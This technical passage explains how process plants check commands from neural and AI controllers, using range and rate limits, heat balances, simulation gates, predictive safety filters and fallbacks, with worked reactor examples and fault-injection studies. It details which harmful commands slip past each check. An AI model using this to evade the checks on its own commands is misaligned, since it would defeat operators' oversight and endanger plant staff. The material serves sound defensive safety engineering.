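In the cooled tank at 80 °C, coolant at 70 °C removes all 500 kW of reaction heat with the valve 40 percent open. Scale then builds up on the jacket wall and slowly halves the heat that the jacket removes per degree of difference between tank and coolant. To remove the same 500 kW, the coolant now has to be at 60 °C. If each percentage point of valve opening lowers the coolant temperature by 0.2 °C, the controller opens the valve to 90 percent, where its output is clamped. The tank is still at 80 °C, so the alarm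 at 90 °C has not sounded. Any further fouling, or a slightly warmer feed, will now heat the tank because the controller cannot add more cooling.

The tank becomes dangerous well before the valve reaches its limit. At 80 °C, each extra degree adds about 35 kW of reaction heat. With a clean jacket, it also adds 50 kW of cooling, so a small temperature rise dies away even if the valve doesn't move. Fouling reduces this extra cooling. When the valve is about 62 percent open, the extra cooling falls below 35 kW per degree, and a small rise grows by itself. From then on, only the controller's continual corrections hold the tank at 80 °C, and a frozen command that would have been harmless earlier can start a runaway.

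An alarm on the valve position or a joint chart of valve position, feed and temperature would reveal this. Detection is harder when a neural controller adjusts many valves at once, because it can spread the compensation across all of them and leave each one only slightly away from its usual position.

### What the safety instrumented system adds

One could argue that the safety instrumented system will shut the plant down whatever the controller or the operator does. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) set out the requirements for such systems in the process industries in IEC 61511. The discussion below refers to the first edition, from 2003. Primatech's *Changes in the Second Edition of IEC 61511* describes revisions to it.

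In its guidance on the standard, IEC says that engineers normally separate the safety system's sensors, logic, final valves and wiring from those of the control system. With this separation, a neural controller that closes a cooling valve can't also switch off the trip, hold the shutdown valve open or change the reading that the trip uses. A shared device such as the bubbler tube would need extra analysis, because its failure could both create the hazard and disable the protection.

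Two separate systems can still fail for the same reason. They may use the same type of sensor with the same kind of connection to the process, and the same deposit can plug both connections. IEC gives an example of a system that reduces risk by a factor of about 3,300 and a simpler one that reduces it by a factor of about 130. Together they reduce risk by less than the product of the two, about 430,000, because some causes affect both systems.

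Under the same guidance, engineers who don't meet the full standard can claim only a risk reduction factor of less than 10 for protection inside the control system. The claim also depends on how independent the protection is from the original fault, so a check that runs on the same computer as the neural controller would get little credit.

A trip is also designed for an expected number of demands. Suppose it fails once in every 100 demands. If a conventional controller places a demand on it once in ten years, the expected accident rate is one in 1,000 years. If a neural controller does so once a year, the rate rises to one in 100 years, even though the trip hasn't changed. IEC warns that uncontrolled changes to the control system can increase demand on the safety system. When demands come more than once a year, it recommends treating the trip as a function in continuous use, because the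 trip's failure rate then largely determines the risk.

Some hazards have no trip at all. Under the IEC (2003) standard, engineers derive safety functions from the hazards their risk assessment identified, so a hazard they overlooked gets none. For some recognised hazards, they may decide that relief valves are enough. The tower at Texas City had relief valves but no automatic device to stop it overfilling. The valves opened for six minutes and relieved the pressure, but they sent nearly 200,000 litres of flammable liquid into a drum with a vent open to the air. The liquid that escaped fuelled the explosion.

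Where a trip exists, it typically activates when one measurement passes a threshold outside the normal range, so, like an alarm, it misses dangerous combinations of measurements that are each within their normal range. The unstable reactor is already beyond recovery at 350 K if it holds 0.8 mol/L of reactant, but that temperature is still below the threshold of a high-temperature trip.

The shutdown action also has to work in the state the plant has reached. Stopping the feed, a common choice, would not stop the runaway in this reactor at 365 K. The contents still hold about 0.4 mol/L of reactant, enough to heat them by another 84 K if no heat escaped. The feed enters at 350 K and cools the contents. Even with the coldest coolant, they would at first heat at 67 K a minute without the feed, compared with 52 with it. A trip for this reactor would have to act several seconds earlier or do something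 stronger, such as dumping the contents or adding a substance that stops the reaction.

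## What reasonableness checks test and what they let through

A reasonableness check can reject a value long before a trip would act. Control systems have several such checks built in, but these mostly test instrument readings, so they do little to stop a wrong command that a network has calculated from good readings.

### The checks built into a control system

Rockwell Automation's *PAI PV limits and delays* documents the settings for one common building block, a piece of controller software that takes in a single instrument reading. An engineer can set:

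- a stuck time limit, in seconds, after which the block reports that an unchanging reading is stuck
- high and low limits, outside which it reports a failed reading
- a deadband around those limits, so that the status doesn't flicker when a reading hovers near one of them
- an on-delay, the time a reading must stay out of range before the block reports it, and an off-delay, the time it must stay in range before the report clears

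Suppose the thermometer on the cooled tank has limits of 0 and 150 °C, an on-delay of 5 seconds and a stuck time limit of one hour. If a broken wire sends the reading to −20 °C, the block reports a failure after 5 seconds. If the thermometer reads 80 °C while the tank is at 95 °C, the reading passes the range limits. The stuck check reports a failure only if the reading doesn't change at all for an hour, so a little electrical noise in the last digit is enough to keep it from triggering.

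The delays prevent nuisance reports but reduce the time left to act. On the unstable reactor, an alarm at 355 K left about ten seconds, so a ten-second on-delay at that threshold would use up all of that time.

A rate-of-change check also uses the previous reading. Sharma (2005), in *The power of Velocity Limit (VL)*, describes one that he set up as a process engineer at an Essar Steel plant in India. A gas compressor there had a discharge temperature of about 70 °C and tripped at 90 °C, which stopped the whole process. Loose connections could make the reading jump to 90 °C while the gas temperature was normal, so Sharma set a limit of 5 °C per scan. If the reading jumps by more than that, the control system discards it, substitutes a fixed 70 °C, puts any controller in the loop into manual and alerts the operator.

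The real temperature rises by at most about 5 °C a minute. Even at one scan a second, that is 0.08 °C per scan, a sixtieth of the limit. Real overheating therefore passes the check and reaches the trip, as Sharma intended. Overheating caused by a bad command also passes, because the gas warms at a physically possible speed whatever the cause.

While the system reads the substituted value of 70 °C, a real rise in temperature can't trip the compressor through that instrument. Sharma argues that the substitution doesn't bypass safety, since the operator knows the instrument is faulty, but the protection then depends on how quickly someone repairs the instrument.

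### What each kind of information adds

The rules form an order by how much information they use. The table applies each level to the cooled tank, with invented limits.

| Information used | Example rule | Rejects | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The value alone | Valve opening between 10 and 90 percent | A command of 120 percent | Any ordinary opening, however hot the tank |
| The value and its history | No move larger than 2 points a minute | A jump from 40 to 20 percent | A series of 2-point closures |
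| A second signal | No closing of the cooling valve while the tank is over 1 °C too hot | The first move of a controller with an inverted gain | The same move if the thermometer reads low |
| A physical relation | Heat carried off by the cooling water within 10 percent of the heat the feed should release | Operation while unreacted feed builds up | A bad command that has not yet taken effect |

Each level of checks distinguishes plant states that the level above it cannot, but two states with the same value for every input still get the same result.

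A second signal can be used to check either an instrument or a command. To check a thermometer, its reading can be compared with that of another in the same tank. If random noise in each has a standard deviation of 0.5 °C, the difference between them has a standard deviation of about 0.7 °C, and an engineer might set the limit at three times that, 2.1 °C. This catches a thermometer that reads 6 °C low but misses one that reads 1.5 °C low. It also misses every wrong command, because the readings of two accurate thermometers still agree when the network overheats the tank. Only a rule that compares the command with the temperature, like the one in the table, can reject a wrong command.

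That rule would also block some correct moves. When a hot tank is cooling quickly, for example, a good controller starts to close the valve before the temperature reaches the setpoint, so that it doesn't overshoot. An engineer could add the speed of cooling as a third input, and each such repair makes the rule more like a model of the tank.

Checking the physical relation in the last row takes only arithmetic. The cooling water removes heat at a rate equal to its flow times its heat capacity times its temperature rise. Suppose the feed carries enough reactant to release 500 kW, the tank temperature is steady, and the water removes only 400 kW. A fifth of the heat is missing, so either a fifth of the reactant is accumulating or an instrument is wrong. At Texas City, a similar balance of inflow and outflow would have shown liquid building up in the tower. But an error in the current command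 shows up in such a balance only after the plant has responded.

### How many harmful errors the checks missed

Programmers call a check of this kind an executable assertion when the controller's software runs it, testing a statement about a variable. Around 2000, Hiller noted in *Executable Assertions for Detecting Data Errors in Embedded Control Systems* that engineers often knew little about how well such tests worked. He measured their effectiveness on a controller for aircraft-arresting gear, in which a cable across the runway catches the aircraft and a computer sets the hydraulic pressure that brakes the cable drums.

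Hiller chose 7 of the controller's 24 signals as essential. He set limits on the value and rate of change of three continuous signals, which were the pressure setpoint, the measured pressure and the command to the pressure valve. The other four were counters or similar signals that could advance only in small or fixed steps. He then flipped each of the 16 bits in each signal, repeating the flip every 20 milliseconds, while a simulator ran 25 landings with different aircraft weights and speeds. A run counted as a failure if the deceleration, the force on the aircraft or the stopping distance exceeded its specified limit.

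Over 2,800 runs, the assertions caught 74 percent of all errors and 99.6 percent of those that led to failure. They caught every error in the counters, but only 60 percent in the pressure setpoint, 54 percent in the measured pressure and 4 percent in the valve command. Hiller explains that continuous signals need generous limits, so small changes pass. The valve command most closely resembles a neural controller's output, but errors in it caused too few failures to give a reliable detection rate for the harmful ones.

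In a second experiment, Hiller flipped random bits anywhere in the program's data memory and its stack, the area for temporary values. The paper's abstract gives a detection rate of 81 percent for errors that caused failure, but that figure covers only the data memory. The rate was 14 percent in the stack and 39 percent over both areas. The combined rate may still be too high, because the stack made up about 70 percent of the memory tested but received only a quarter of the injected errors.

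A check can also detect an error too late. With every assertion active in the first experiment, the first detection came after half a second on average, but the slowest took nearly 8 seconds. A whole landing takes 5 to 15 seconds.

A year later, Vinter, Aidemark and colleagues tested a controller that holds an engine's speed by moving its throttle between 0 and 70 degrees (*Reducing Critical Failures for Control Algorithms Using Executable Assertions*). The original program clamped its output to that range. Of 9,290 random bit flips in the processor, 466 produced a wrong throttle command that nothing detected. In 416 of these, the effect on the engine was minor because feedback corrected the error as it would any outside disturbance. The other 50 were severe, and in 11 of them the throttle stayed fully open or fully closed until the test ended.

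Most of the severe cases came from damage to the controller's stored state, a running total of past errors. Vinter and colleagues added checks that this state and the output were within range. When either was out of range, the program restored that variable's previous value. In a new test with 2,372 bit flips, 4 had severe effects (0.17 percent, down from 0.54 percent), and none locked the throttle.

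One explanation of the remaining errors is that the stored state jumps from about 10 degrees to 69. Because 69 is a valid angle, the assertion accepts it, and the throttle takes about a second to recover. A rate limit would have caught the state moving about 59 degrees in one 15-millisecond step, but not drifting to 69 over a minute.

### Range limits inside a neural network

Both of those controllers ran conventional code. *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction* (Chen, Li and Pattabiraman, 2020) moved the range check inside neural networks. Its method, Ranger, first runs a sample of the training data through the network and records the largest value that each activation layer produces. In operation, it reduces any larger value to that maximum, both in the activation layers and in certain layers that follow them.

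Chen and colleagues flipped one random bit per calculation in six image classifiers and two networks that steer a car from camera images. The steering networks are more like a process controller, since each outputs a number for an actuator. The next table shows the share of harmful errors that got past the checks in each experiment, calculated from the published rates. "Harmful" means a failed landing for Hiller, a severe throttle error for Vinter and colleagues, and a wrong label or a large steering error for Chen and colleagues.

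| Experiment | Harmful errors that remained |
|---|---|
| Hiller, errors in the checked signals | 0.4% |
| Hiller, errors anywhere in memory | 61% |
| Vinter and colleagues, throttle controller | About 31% |
| Chen and colleagues, six classifiers | About 3% |
| Chen and colleagues, Comma.ai steering network | About 2% |
| Chen and colleagues, Nvidia Dave steering network | 36% |

The Dave network did badly because its last step is an arctangent, which can turn a small internal error into a large steering error. Two choices in the experiment also favour the method. Steering errors counted only above a threshold of at least 15 degrees, so a network that steered 10 degrees off course counted as correct. Chen and colleagues injected no faults into the final layer, whose values lead directly to the output, because they had found that range limits don't help there.

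*RangeGuard* (Ko, Yeon and colleagues, 2026) extends these experiments to language models. It protects the memory of graphics processors by storing a short code for the range in which each number lies. If a memory error moves a number into another range, the hardware restores the right range and substitutes a typical value from it. With this protection, a small Llama model kept working at a bit error rate of one in a million, about a thousand times the rate at which most unprotected runs were reduced to guessing. The design leaves errors within a range undetected because they seldom affect the model's accuracy.

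*Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026) reports that injecting one fault gave abnormal results in 21.7 percent of runs on average, and injecting eight did so in 85.6 percent. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) introduces a tool that injects faults at different stages of a language model's calculation to trace how they spread. Both papers cover newer networks, but the faults they study are still random hardware errors.

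### Why learned errors are harder to catch

The high detection rates depend on larger errors doing more harm. A 16-bit number stores its value in bits worth 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 32,768. A check that allows steps of up to 100 units misses a flip in any of the seven lowest bits, which changes the value by at most 64, and catches a flip in any of the nine highest. A change of 64 units rarely matters, so the errors the check misses are mostly harmless.

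The link is even stronger in neural networks. Ko and colleagues show that in bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, flipping the top exponent bit turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10<sup>38</sup>, while flipping a fraction bit changes a number by at most half its value. According to Chen and colleagues, most operations in a network preserve order, so a larger input error gives a larger output error. A fault can therefore damage the output only if its error is large where it starts, and a range limit removes large values.

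The harm a learned error does has little to do with its size. The reactor controller with the inverted gain closed its valve by 4 percent when it should have opened it by 1 percent. Both moves are small, and the harm comes from moving the valve in the wrong direction. Ranger would probably pass the calculation at every layer, because its limits come from the same training data from which the network learned the false gain. Training pushes a network's outputs toward values that are common in its training data, and a check built from that data accepts such values.

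Learned errors also last longer than most bit flips. A bit flip in an output usually disappears at the next calculation, and the feedback loop corrects its effect. Vinter and colleagues found severe consequences mainly when the flip damaged a stored value that the controller kept reusing. A false gain in the network persists in a similar way, affecting every command calculated in the operating region where the gain is wrong.

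Running the same network on a second computer doesn't catch learned errors either, because both computers will make them. The two will disagree if one suffers a random fault. Hiller points out that assertions, unlike a duplicate computer, can in principle detect software errors as well as hardware ones. He tested only hardware errors, however, so his 99.6 percent result is very little evidence that assertions would catch a network's learned errors.

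### The price of tighter limits

If ordinary errors pass the checks, an engineer can narrow the limits. Chen and colleagues tested how this affected the accuracy of a retrained version of the Dave steering network running without faults. They lowered the limit on internal values from the maximum in the training sample to the 99.9th, 99th and 98th percentiles.

| Limit set at | Root-mean-square steering error | Average steering error |
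|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 6.07° | 2.65° |
| 99.9th percentile | 8.57° | 2.88° |
| 99th percentile | 12.37° | 4.08° |
| 98th percentile | 13.94° | 4.88° |

Setting the limit at the 99.9th percentile cut the average rate of harmful errors from 22.5 percent without protection to 2.9 percent. The average error rose by only 9 percent, and Chen and colleagues call the accuracy loss marginal, but the root-mean-square error, which gives extra weight to large mistakes, rose by 41 percent. The tighter limit must therefore have made the output much worse on some frames while barely affecting most of them. Those could be the frames where the car needs to turn sharply.

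Tightening a reasonableness check makes it reject more correct commands. Suppose a controller sends one command a minute, or 525,600 a year, and an engineer sets the largest permitted move at the 99.9th percentile of past moves. If the new controller moves the valve much as the old one did, the check rejects about 526 correct moves a year. If it also stops five wrong commands in that time, operators get about 100 false rejections for every correct one, and they may start to override the check. The rejections also cluster around pump failures and sudden feed changes, when a controller makes its largest moves.

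Rejecting a correct command can then cause the accident. When the unstable reactor reaches 355 K, its coolant must drop immediately from 300 K to 285 K, a step of 15 K. If a check rejects steps over 10 K and the fallback holds the last accepted command, the coolant stays at 300 K and the reactor passes 370 K about 18 seconds later.

Engineers can set separate limits for each operating mode, as Hiller's scheme allows. For example, the limits for start-up could permit moves that the limits for steady running would reject. This works only if the selected mode matches the plant's condition. A plant entering an upset is usually still in its normal mode when the first large correction is needed, so the normal limits could block it.

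Hiller's scheme also allows different limits for increases and decreases. An engineer could let the tank's cooling valve open quickly but close only slowly, so that the check never delays emergency cooling. This works as long as more cooling is safer. But in the cold tank with unreacted feed building up, the check would let the network add cooling at full speed.

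## Checking a command against a first-principles model

The next step beyond reasonableness rules is to check commands with a first-principles model, which predicts what a proposed command will do from the plant's current state. A balance check uses the simplest part of the model to test whether the command satisfies mass and energy conservation at the current flows. A simulation gate runs the whole model forward under the command and blocks it if the simulated plant crosses a safety limit. A predictive safety filter also searches for alternatives and sends the command closest to the proposed one that still leaves the plant a safe way to continue.

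### Balances at the current flows

Subtracting the commanded outflow from the inflow would have exposed the error that made the storage tank overflow after five hours. A rule could reject any outflow that would fill the tank in less than eight hours, unless the operator has asked for a higher level.

A balance calculated from a faulty meter can be wrong. If the inflow meter reads 98 m³/h when the true inflow is 100 m³/h, an outflow of 98 m³/h appears to balance, but the tank still fills. Extra meters can reveal which one is wrong. Stanley (1993), in *Neural Networks for Fault Diagnosis Based on Model Errors or Data Reconciliation*, describes a pipeline with six flow meters in a row. This gives five balances, one for each stretch between neighbouring meters, and in each the inflow minus the outflow should be close to zero. If the third meter reads too high, the balance before it is negative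 and the one after it is positive. A leak between the second and third meters affects only the balance for that stretch.

A related method, data reconciliation, adjusts all the readings as little as possible to make them satisfy the balances, and adjusts readings from more accurate meters less. If one of six equally accurate meters measuring the same flow reads too high by b, the method lowers that reading by 5b/6 and raises each of the others by b/6.

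Stanley fed such patterns to neural networks that diagnose instrument faults. He argues that balances hold for flows of any size, whereas a network trained on raw readings may never have learned conservation and can fail outside its training data. In his simulated tests, networks given the reconciled adjustments did better than networks given raw readings when the sensor errors were much larger than the noise, though they still misclassified at least about 4 percent of cases. When the errors were close to the noise, raw readings worked better, with networks misclassifying less than 1 percent of cases at best. All the cases came from one simulator, so the tests did not measure the advantage he expected outside the training data.

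For the cooled tank, the check is a heat balance. Suppose the network has learned a gain with the wrong sign and has responded to a warm tank by closing the coolant valve to 36 percent. The tank has settled at 84 °C, where the reaction gives off 660 kW and the jacket removes the same amount. The network now proposes 34 percent, which would warm the coolant to 71.2 °C and reduce the heat removed to 640 kW. The shortfall is 3 percent, within the 10 percent tolerance used for the heat balance in the previous section, so the check passes a command that would start a runaway.

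A balance also describes only a single moment. During start-up the tank is supposed to gain heat, so a heat surplus doesn't show that the command is wrong. If unreacted feed is building up in a cold tank, the heat balance shows the tank cooling even as the risk of a runaway reaction grows.

### Running the model forward

A simulation gate applies the earlier definition of a wrong command, with the model in place of the plant. To run one on the cooled tank, the model needs one more number, the heat that the contents store. Suppose they store 10,000 kJ for each degree of warming, about as much as 2.4 tonnes of water. The model is then

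$$10{,}000\,\frac{dT}{dt} = 500 \times 2^{(T-80)/10} - 50\,(T - T_c)$$

with time in seconds and heat in kilowatts. The gate has a horizon of 60 minutes and a limit of 100 °C.

1. The gate receives the present state, 84 °C with the valve 36 percent open, and the proposed command, 34 percent.
2. It applies the ordinary checks. The value lies between 10 and 90 percent and the step is 2 points, so both pass.
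3. It copies the state into the model and sets the simulated valve to 34 percent, which gives coolant at 71.2 °C.
4. It simulates the next 60 minutes.
5. The simulated tank passes 100 °C after about 51 minutes, so the gate rejects the command.
6. It repeats the simulation with the valve left at 36 percent. The tank stays at 84 °C, so the gate keeps the valve there.

| Simulated time | Valve at 34% | Valve at 36% |
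|---|---|---|
| 0 min | 84 °C | 84 °C |
| 19 min | 86 °C | 84 °C |
| 34 min | 88 °C | 84 °C |
| 42 min | 90 °C, alarm | 84 °C |
| 48 min | 94 °C | 84 °C |
| 51 min | 100 °C | 84 °C |

The 20 kW surplus shrinks to 17 kW near 85 °C, so the tank appears to drift harmlessly for the first half hour, but its temperature rises the last ten degrees in less than ten minutes.

The validator described in *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (2026) works in much the same way, on commands that a language model proposes. Its static checks cover whether the language model may change the variable at all, the value and rate, the time since the last change, and how many actions it has left. The validator then simulates six hours with a nominal model of the plant and compares the proposed action with holding. This comparison matters most when the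 plant is already in trouble, because a command that crosses a limit after three hours may still be the best available if holding would cross it within one.

### What the verdict depends on

With a horizon of 30 minutes instead of 60, the gate would accept the 34 percent command, because the simulated tank is still below 88 °C when the simulation ends. If the gate repeated the check every minute, it would detect the problem only after about 22 minutes, when the real tank is just above 86 °C and the simulation reaches 100 °C within its 30 minutes. The harmful command would already be in force by then, so the gate has to test standing commands as well as new ones. A fallback that holds the last accepted command would keep the harmful one in force.

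A long horizon causes the opposite mistake, because a gate that simulates holding each command for a day would reject the brief, strong cooling that a hot tank needs. An engineer can avoid this by running a copy of the network inside the simulation, where it responds to the simulated temperature as it would to the real one. A network with an inverted gain would then keep closing the simulated valve, and the gate would detect the hazard sooner.

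Small errors in the model can also reverse the result of the check. Suppose the engineer measured the jacket's heat transfer when the jacket was slightly cleaner, and the model still uses 51.5 kW per degree when the true figure is now 50, an error of 3 percent. The model predicts that with the valve at 34 percent the tank will settle at 84.1 °C, so the gate accepts the command, even though the real tank's temperature would run away.

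The usual remedy is to add a margin by running the gate a second time with heat transfer set low, say at 47.5 kW per degree. The 34 percent command then fails. The normal operating point of 80 °C with the valve 40 percent open still passes, because the simulated tank settles below 83 °C. At 45 kW per degree the gate would reject the normal operating point too, because the simulated tank exceeds 100 °C in about 48 minutes. The margin for this tank must therefore cover the uncertainty in heat transfer but stay below 10 percent. If the uncertainty is 10 percent or more, no margin works, and the plant needs a better model or a cooler operating point.

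Other systems tolerate far more. Tian, Hamedmoghadam and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Regularization for Safe Control of Critical Systems*, combine a learned policy with a predictive controller based on an estimated model. They report safe training in simulation even when parameters of the model were more than 60 percent off. The command is a weighted average:

$$a = \beta\,a_{\text{MPC}} + (1-\beta)\,a_{\text{policy}}$$

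The weight β starts near 1 and can fall toward 0 in states that have become familiar to the policy. This is useful for training but is not a permanent check, because the model loses its influence there, and a false sensor reading can make a dangerous state look familiar.

Faults outside the model are harder to cover with a margin. In an earlier example, a stuck supply valve made the coolant 2 °C warmer than it should be at every valve opening. With the valve at 40 percent, the real tank starts at 80 °C and passes 100 °C after about half an hour. The gate's model assumes coolant at 70 °C, and in that model any tank below 90 °C returns to 80 °C. Each minute the gate restarts its forecast from the latest temperature and approves the command again, until the tank reaches 90 °C. The high alarm also sounds at 90 °C, so the gate adds no protection beyond the alarm. A thermometer on the coolant would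 solve this particular problem. A record of the gate's forecasts would too, because the tank keeps ending up hotter than predicted.

The simulation also has to start from the true state. If the thermometer reads 84 °C while the tank is at 88 °C, the gate predicts that a valve at 36 percent will keep the tank steady, but the tank actually passes 100 °C in about half an hour. *OperAItor* (2026), a framework for AI agents that operate a simulated chemical process, avoids this problem for its eleven protective interlocks by basing them on the true simulated state, while the controller receives biased or noisy measurements. A gate on a real plant has only measurements and estimates, and a later section covers how to check them.

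### The nearest command with a safe continuation

A gate can only accept or reject. Kim Wabersich and Melanie Zeilinger, control engineers at ETH Zurich, designed a filter that corrects the command. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, start with a simplified version that assumes a perfect model. At each step the filter solves this problem:

$$\begin{aligned}
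\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \quad & \|u_L - u_0\| \\
\text{subject to} \quad & x_{i+1} = f(x_i, u_i) \\
& x_i \in X \\
& u_i \in U \\
& (x_i, u_i) \in Z_c \\
& x_N \in S \\
& x_0 = x(k)
\end{aligned}$$

Here u<sub>L</sub> is the command from the learned controller, and u<sub>0</sub> to u<sub>N−1</sub> are the commands in a plan N steps long. The plan is a backup that the filter does not normally complete, since it sends only u<sub>0</sub> and then plans again.

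| Line | What it requires on the cooled tank |
|---|---|
| Minimise ‖u<sub>L</sub> − u<sub>0</sub>‖ | The first valve opening is as close as possible to the network's |
| x<sub>i+1</sub> = f(x<sub>i</sub>, u<sub>i</sub>) | Each predicted state follows from the one before, according to the model |
| x<sub>i</sub> in X | The predicted temperature stays below 100 °C |
| u<sub>i</sub> in U | The valve stays between 10 and 90 percent |
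| (x<sub>i</sub>, u<sub>i</sub>) in Z<sub>c</sub> | The plan stays where engineers trust the model |
| x<sub>N</sub> in S | The plan ends somewhere known to be safe, such as 78 to 82 °C with the valve at 40 percent |
| x<sub>0</sub> = x(k) | The plan starts from the present state |

A finite plan is enough to show that the plant can stay safe, because the plan's last state must lie in the end region S. Without this condition, a plan could end with the tank at 99 °C and still heating. S must have a controller that keeps the plant safe after the plan ends. For the tank, holding the valve at 40 percent is enough, because any temperature near 80 °C then returns to 80 °C. To include the rate limit, an engineer adds the previous valve position to the state.

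The filter can accept a command that the gate rejects. For example, the network may propose a valve opening of 34 percent at 84 °C. One minute at that opening warms the tank by about 0.1 °C. The valve can then open by 2 points a minute to 40 percent, which brings the tank back below 82 °C within about a quarter of an hour. Because this safe continuation exists, the filter sends 34 percent unchanged. It overrides a command only when that command would leave no plan that ends in S.

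This restricts the network least, but a network with an inverted gain could close the valve minute after minute. The filter would then keep the tank near the edge of the control invariant set, where a small model error does the most damage.

If the filter finds no full-length plan at some step, it follows the rest of the last good plan. Wabersich and Zeilinger do this by solving the problem again with the horizon one step shorter each time. When the horizon reaches zero, the plant is in S and the controller for that region takes over. The guarantee requires a feasible plan at the first step, so an operator who switches the filter on during an upset can't rely on it.

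For an imperfect model, the filter tightens every limit by a fraction that grows along the plan:

$$\epsilon_i = \epsilon\,\frac{1-\sqrt{\rho}^{\,i}}{1-\sqrt{\rho}}$$

The number ε sets the size of the first reduction, and ρ, between 0 and 1, describes how quickly feedback can remove a deviation. The closer ρ is to 1, the slower the recovery and the larger the reduction. Their main theorem is that, if the first plan is feasible, then for any ε the filter keeps the plant safe with a chosen probability as long as the model error is below some limit. The theorem gives no value for this limit, which they suggest finding by repeated simulation.

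In the simulated test, a learning algorithm had to swing a pendulum upright, to 180 degrees, without passing 185. It succeeded after 8 attempts with no violation, and the filter intervened less often as the model improved. Without the filter, the same policy broke the limit. The test used ε = 0.02 and ρ = 0.99 with 20 steps, so by the last step of each plan the limits had shrunk by 38 percent. This is workable for a pendulum whose backup plan is to fall back to the bottom, but a reactor whose temperature may vary by only ten degrees has much less room for such a reduction.

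Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, note that small deviations from the model's assumptions can make the filter fail. They add a second optimisation problem with softened limits, which always has a solution and, after a violation, steers the plant back to states where the original filter works. They demonstrate this on numerical examples.

### Predicting hazards for the protective layer

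Gates and filters stand between the network and the plant, whereas Masoud Soroush of Drexel University, Mohseni Ahooyi and colleagues use the model higher up, alongside the safety instrumented system. *Model-Predictive Safety System for Predictive Detection of Operation Hazards* defines an operation hazard as a situation in which no control system can prevent the plant from breaking a constraint within the horizon. The system simulates the plant under the most aggressive protective action available and raises an alarm if the simulated plant still breaks the constraint. This test doesn't need the controller's command.

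Each constraint has two alarms. The alarm for "definitely hazardous operation" uses typical values for uncertain quantities such as feed composition. The alarm for "potentially hazardous operation" uses the worst values in their expected ranges. In the cooled tank at 90 °C, the ordinary high alarm sounds. With the valve 90 percent open, cooling could still remove 1,500 kW while the reaction produces 1,000 kW, so the predictive alarm with typical values would stay off if the valve could open at once. It would sound earlier on a tank with a slow valve.

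The predictive system was tested on a simulated batch reactor that makes acrylic resin. The monomer feed contained 0.5 percent of an inhibitor, which delays the reaction and lets unreacted monomer build up. A conventional system raised its alarm when the temperature reached 375 K, 34 minutes into the run. It then set cooling to maximum and stopped the feeds, but the temperature kept rising past the limit. The predictive system raised its alarm after 3.5 minutes and took the same actions, and the reactor stayed below 375 K.

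The half hour gained depended on monitoring the amount of inhibitor in the reactor as well as on forecasting. The designers had included inhibitor in the model and set a limit on it, and the alarm at 3.5 minutes was for that limit. The conventional system monitored only temperature and volume. The forecast covered only 15 minutes, so at 3.5 minutes it could not have shown a temperature violation at 34 minutes. The simulation also assumed that the controller had a perfect model and measurements of every state.

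*Model-Predictive Safety Optimal Actions to Detect and Handle Process Operation Hazards* (Soroush, Samandari Masooleh and colleagues, 2020) extends the system to also work out the best protective action for each constraint in advance. The system then needs at most two simulations per constraint at run time, one with typical values and one with worst-case values.

In one test, the concentration of a simulated reactor's feed jumped from 7 to 9 kmol/m³, and no instrument measured the change. The check with typical values, which include a feed of 7 kmol/m³, found no hazard in any of six forecasts over the next half hour. The worst-case check, which assumed 10 kmol/m³, raised an alarm about five minutes after the jump, and the system stopped the feed. The worst-case check is therefore more useful against unmeasured disturbances, but it covers only the ranges that the designer chose. Soroush and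 colleagues add that forecasting further ahead prevents more accidents but raises more false alarms.

### What to send when the check says no

When a check rejects a command, the valve still needs a position. The simplest choice is to hold the last accepted one. This works only on a plant that settles by itself, and only while nothing else changes. With its valve held at 36 percent, the cooled tank stays at 84 °C, but a disturbance that warms it past about 86.6 °C starts a runaway. On the unstable reactor, holding the valve becomes dangerous within a minute.

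Making no change is safer if the network is a supervisory controller. The check then discards the new setpoint, and the PID loop keeps moving the valve to hold the old one, so the plant can still absorb ordinary disturbances. But the old setpoint may be the problem. If the jacket has fouled and the tank needs to run cooler, rejecting every change leaves the tank too hot.

The Simplex architecture pairs a complex controller, here the network, with a simpler one that engineers have already proved on the plant. A switch monitors the plant's state and has to hand over control while the simpler controller can still recover the plant. Suppose the network has left the cooled tank's valve at 34 percent, and a conventional controller takes over and opens it by 2 percentage points a minute. If it starts at 91 °C, the temperature peaks below 95 °C and then falls. Starting at 92 °C is too late, because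 the reaction speeds up faster than the valve can open. The tank takes about two minutes to warm from 91 to 92 °C.

Engineers have to work out which states the simple controller can recover from, given its rate limits, and place the switching threshold inside that region. They also need to set the simple controller's accumulated error to match the current valve position, or the valve will jump at the switch. If both controllers use the same thermometer, a false reading causes errors in both.

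Shutting the plant down often removes the hazard, but not always. As shown earlier, stopping the feed to the unstable reactor makes it heat faster at first. Equipment can also fail to carry out the shutdown. *OperAItor* gives the example of an interlock that commands a pressure valve to open fully while a fault in the vent limits how much gas can leave. Restarting the plant afterward can also be dangerous, and the Texas City tower overfilled during a restart. If the gate wrongly rejects a few hundred commands a year, the plant can't be shut down each time, so a sensible design holds briefly, then switches to the simple controller, and shuts the plant down only if it keeps moving toward a limit.

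### What the December 2025 guidance recommends

Besides recommending a return to conventional automation or manual control, the joint guidance from CISA, the Australian Signals Directorate and their partner agencies explains how to prepare for one. It says operators should add the AI system's failure states, and ways to bypass or replace it, to their existing functional safety and incident response procedures. Staff who rely on AI may lose the skill to run the plant by hand, so the agencies recommend maintaining that skill. They also suggest training staff to compare AI outputs with other evidence, such as vibration sensor readings or what they see and hear.

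The agencies recommend that operators test in stages, starting on dedicated test equipment, where crude simulations allow quick changes. Operators then move to more realistic non-production systems that include real hardware, and finally to the live plant. They should keep validating the AI model as new plant data arrive, because changes in the process can make it less accurate. The simulation used to check commands also needs continued validation, because a change such as a fouled jacket makes it inaccurate.

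The agencies want the people overseeing the system to understand the conditions in which it fails, including how many false positives to expect relative to real problems. Where AI changes control logic, they recommend fixed points at which a person has to step in, triggered by a safety threshold, a second sensor or a change in the plant's state. The unstable reactor changes too quickly for a person to step in, so it needs an automatic fallback.

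The guidance is voluntary. The agencies note that current international technical standards for AI mostly concern IT systems, so plant operators have little to evaluate a gate or a filter against.

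## Two 2026 experiments with simulated checks on AI commands

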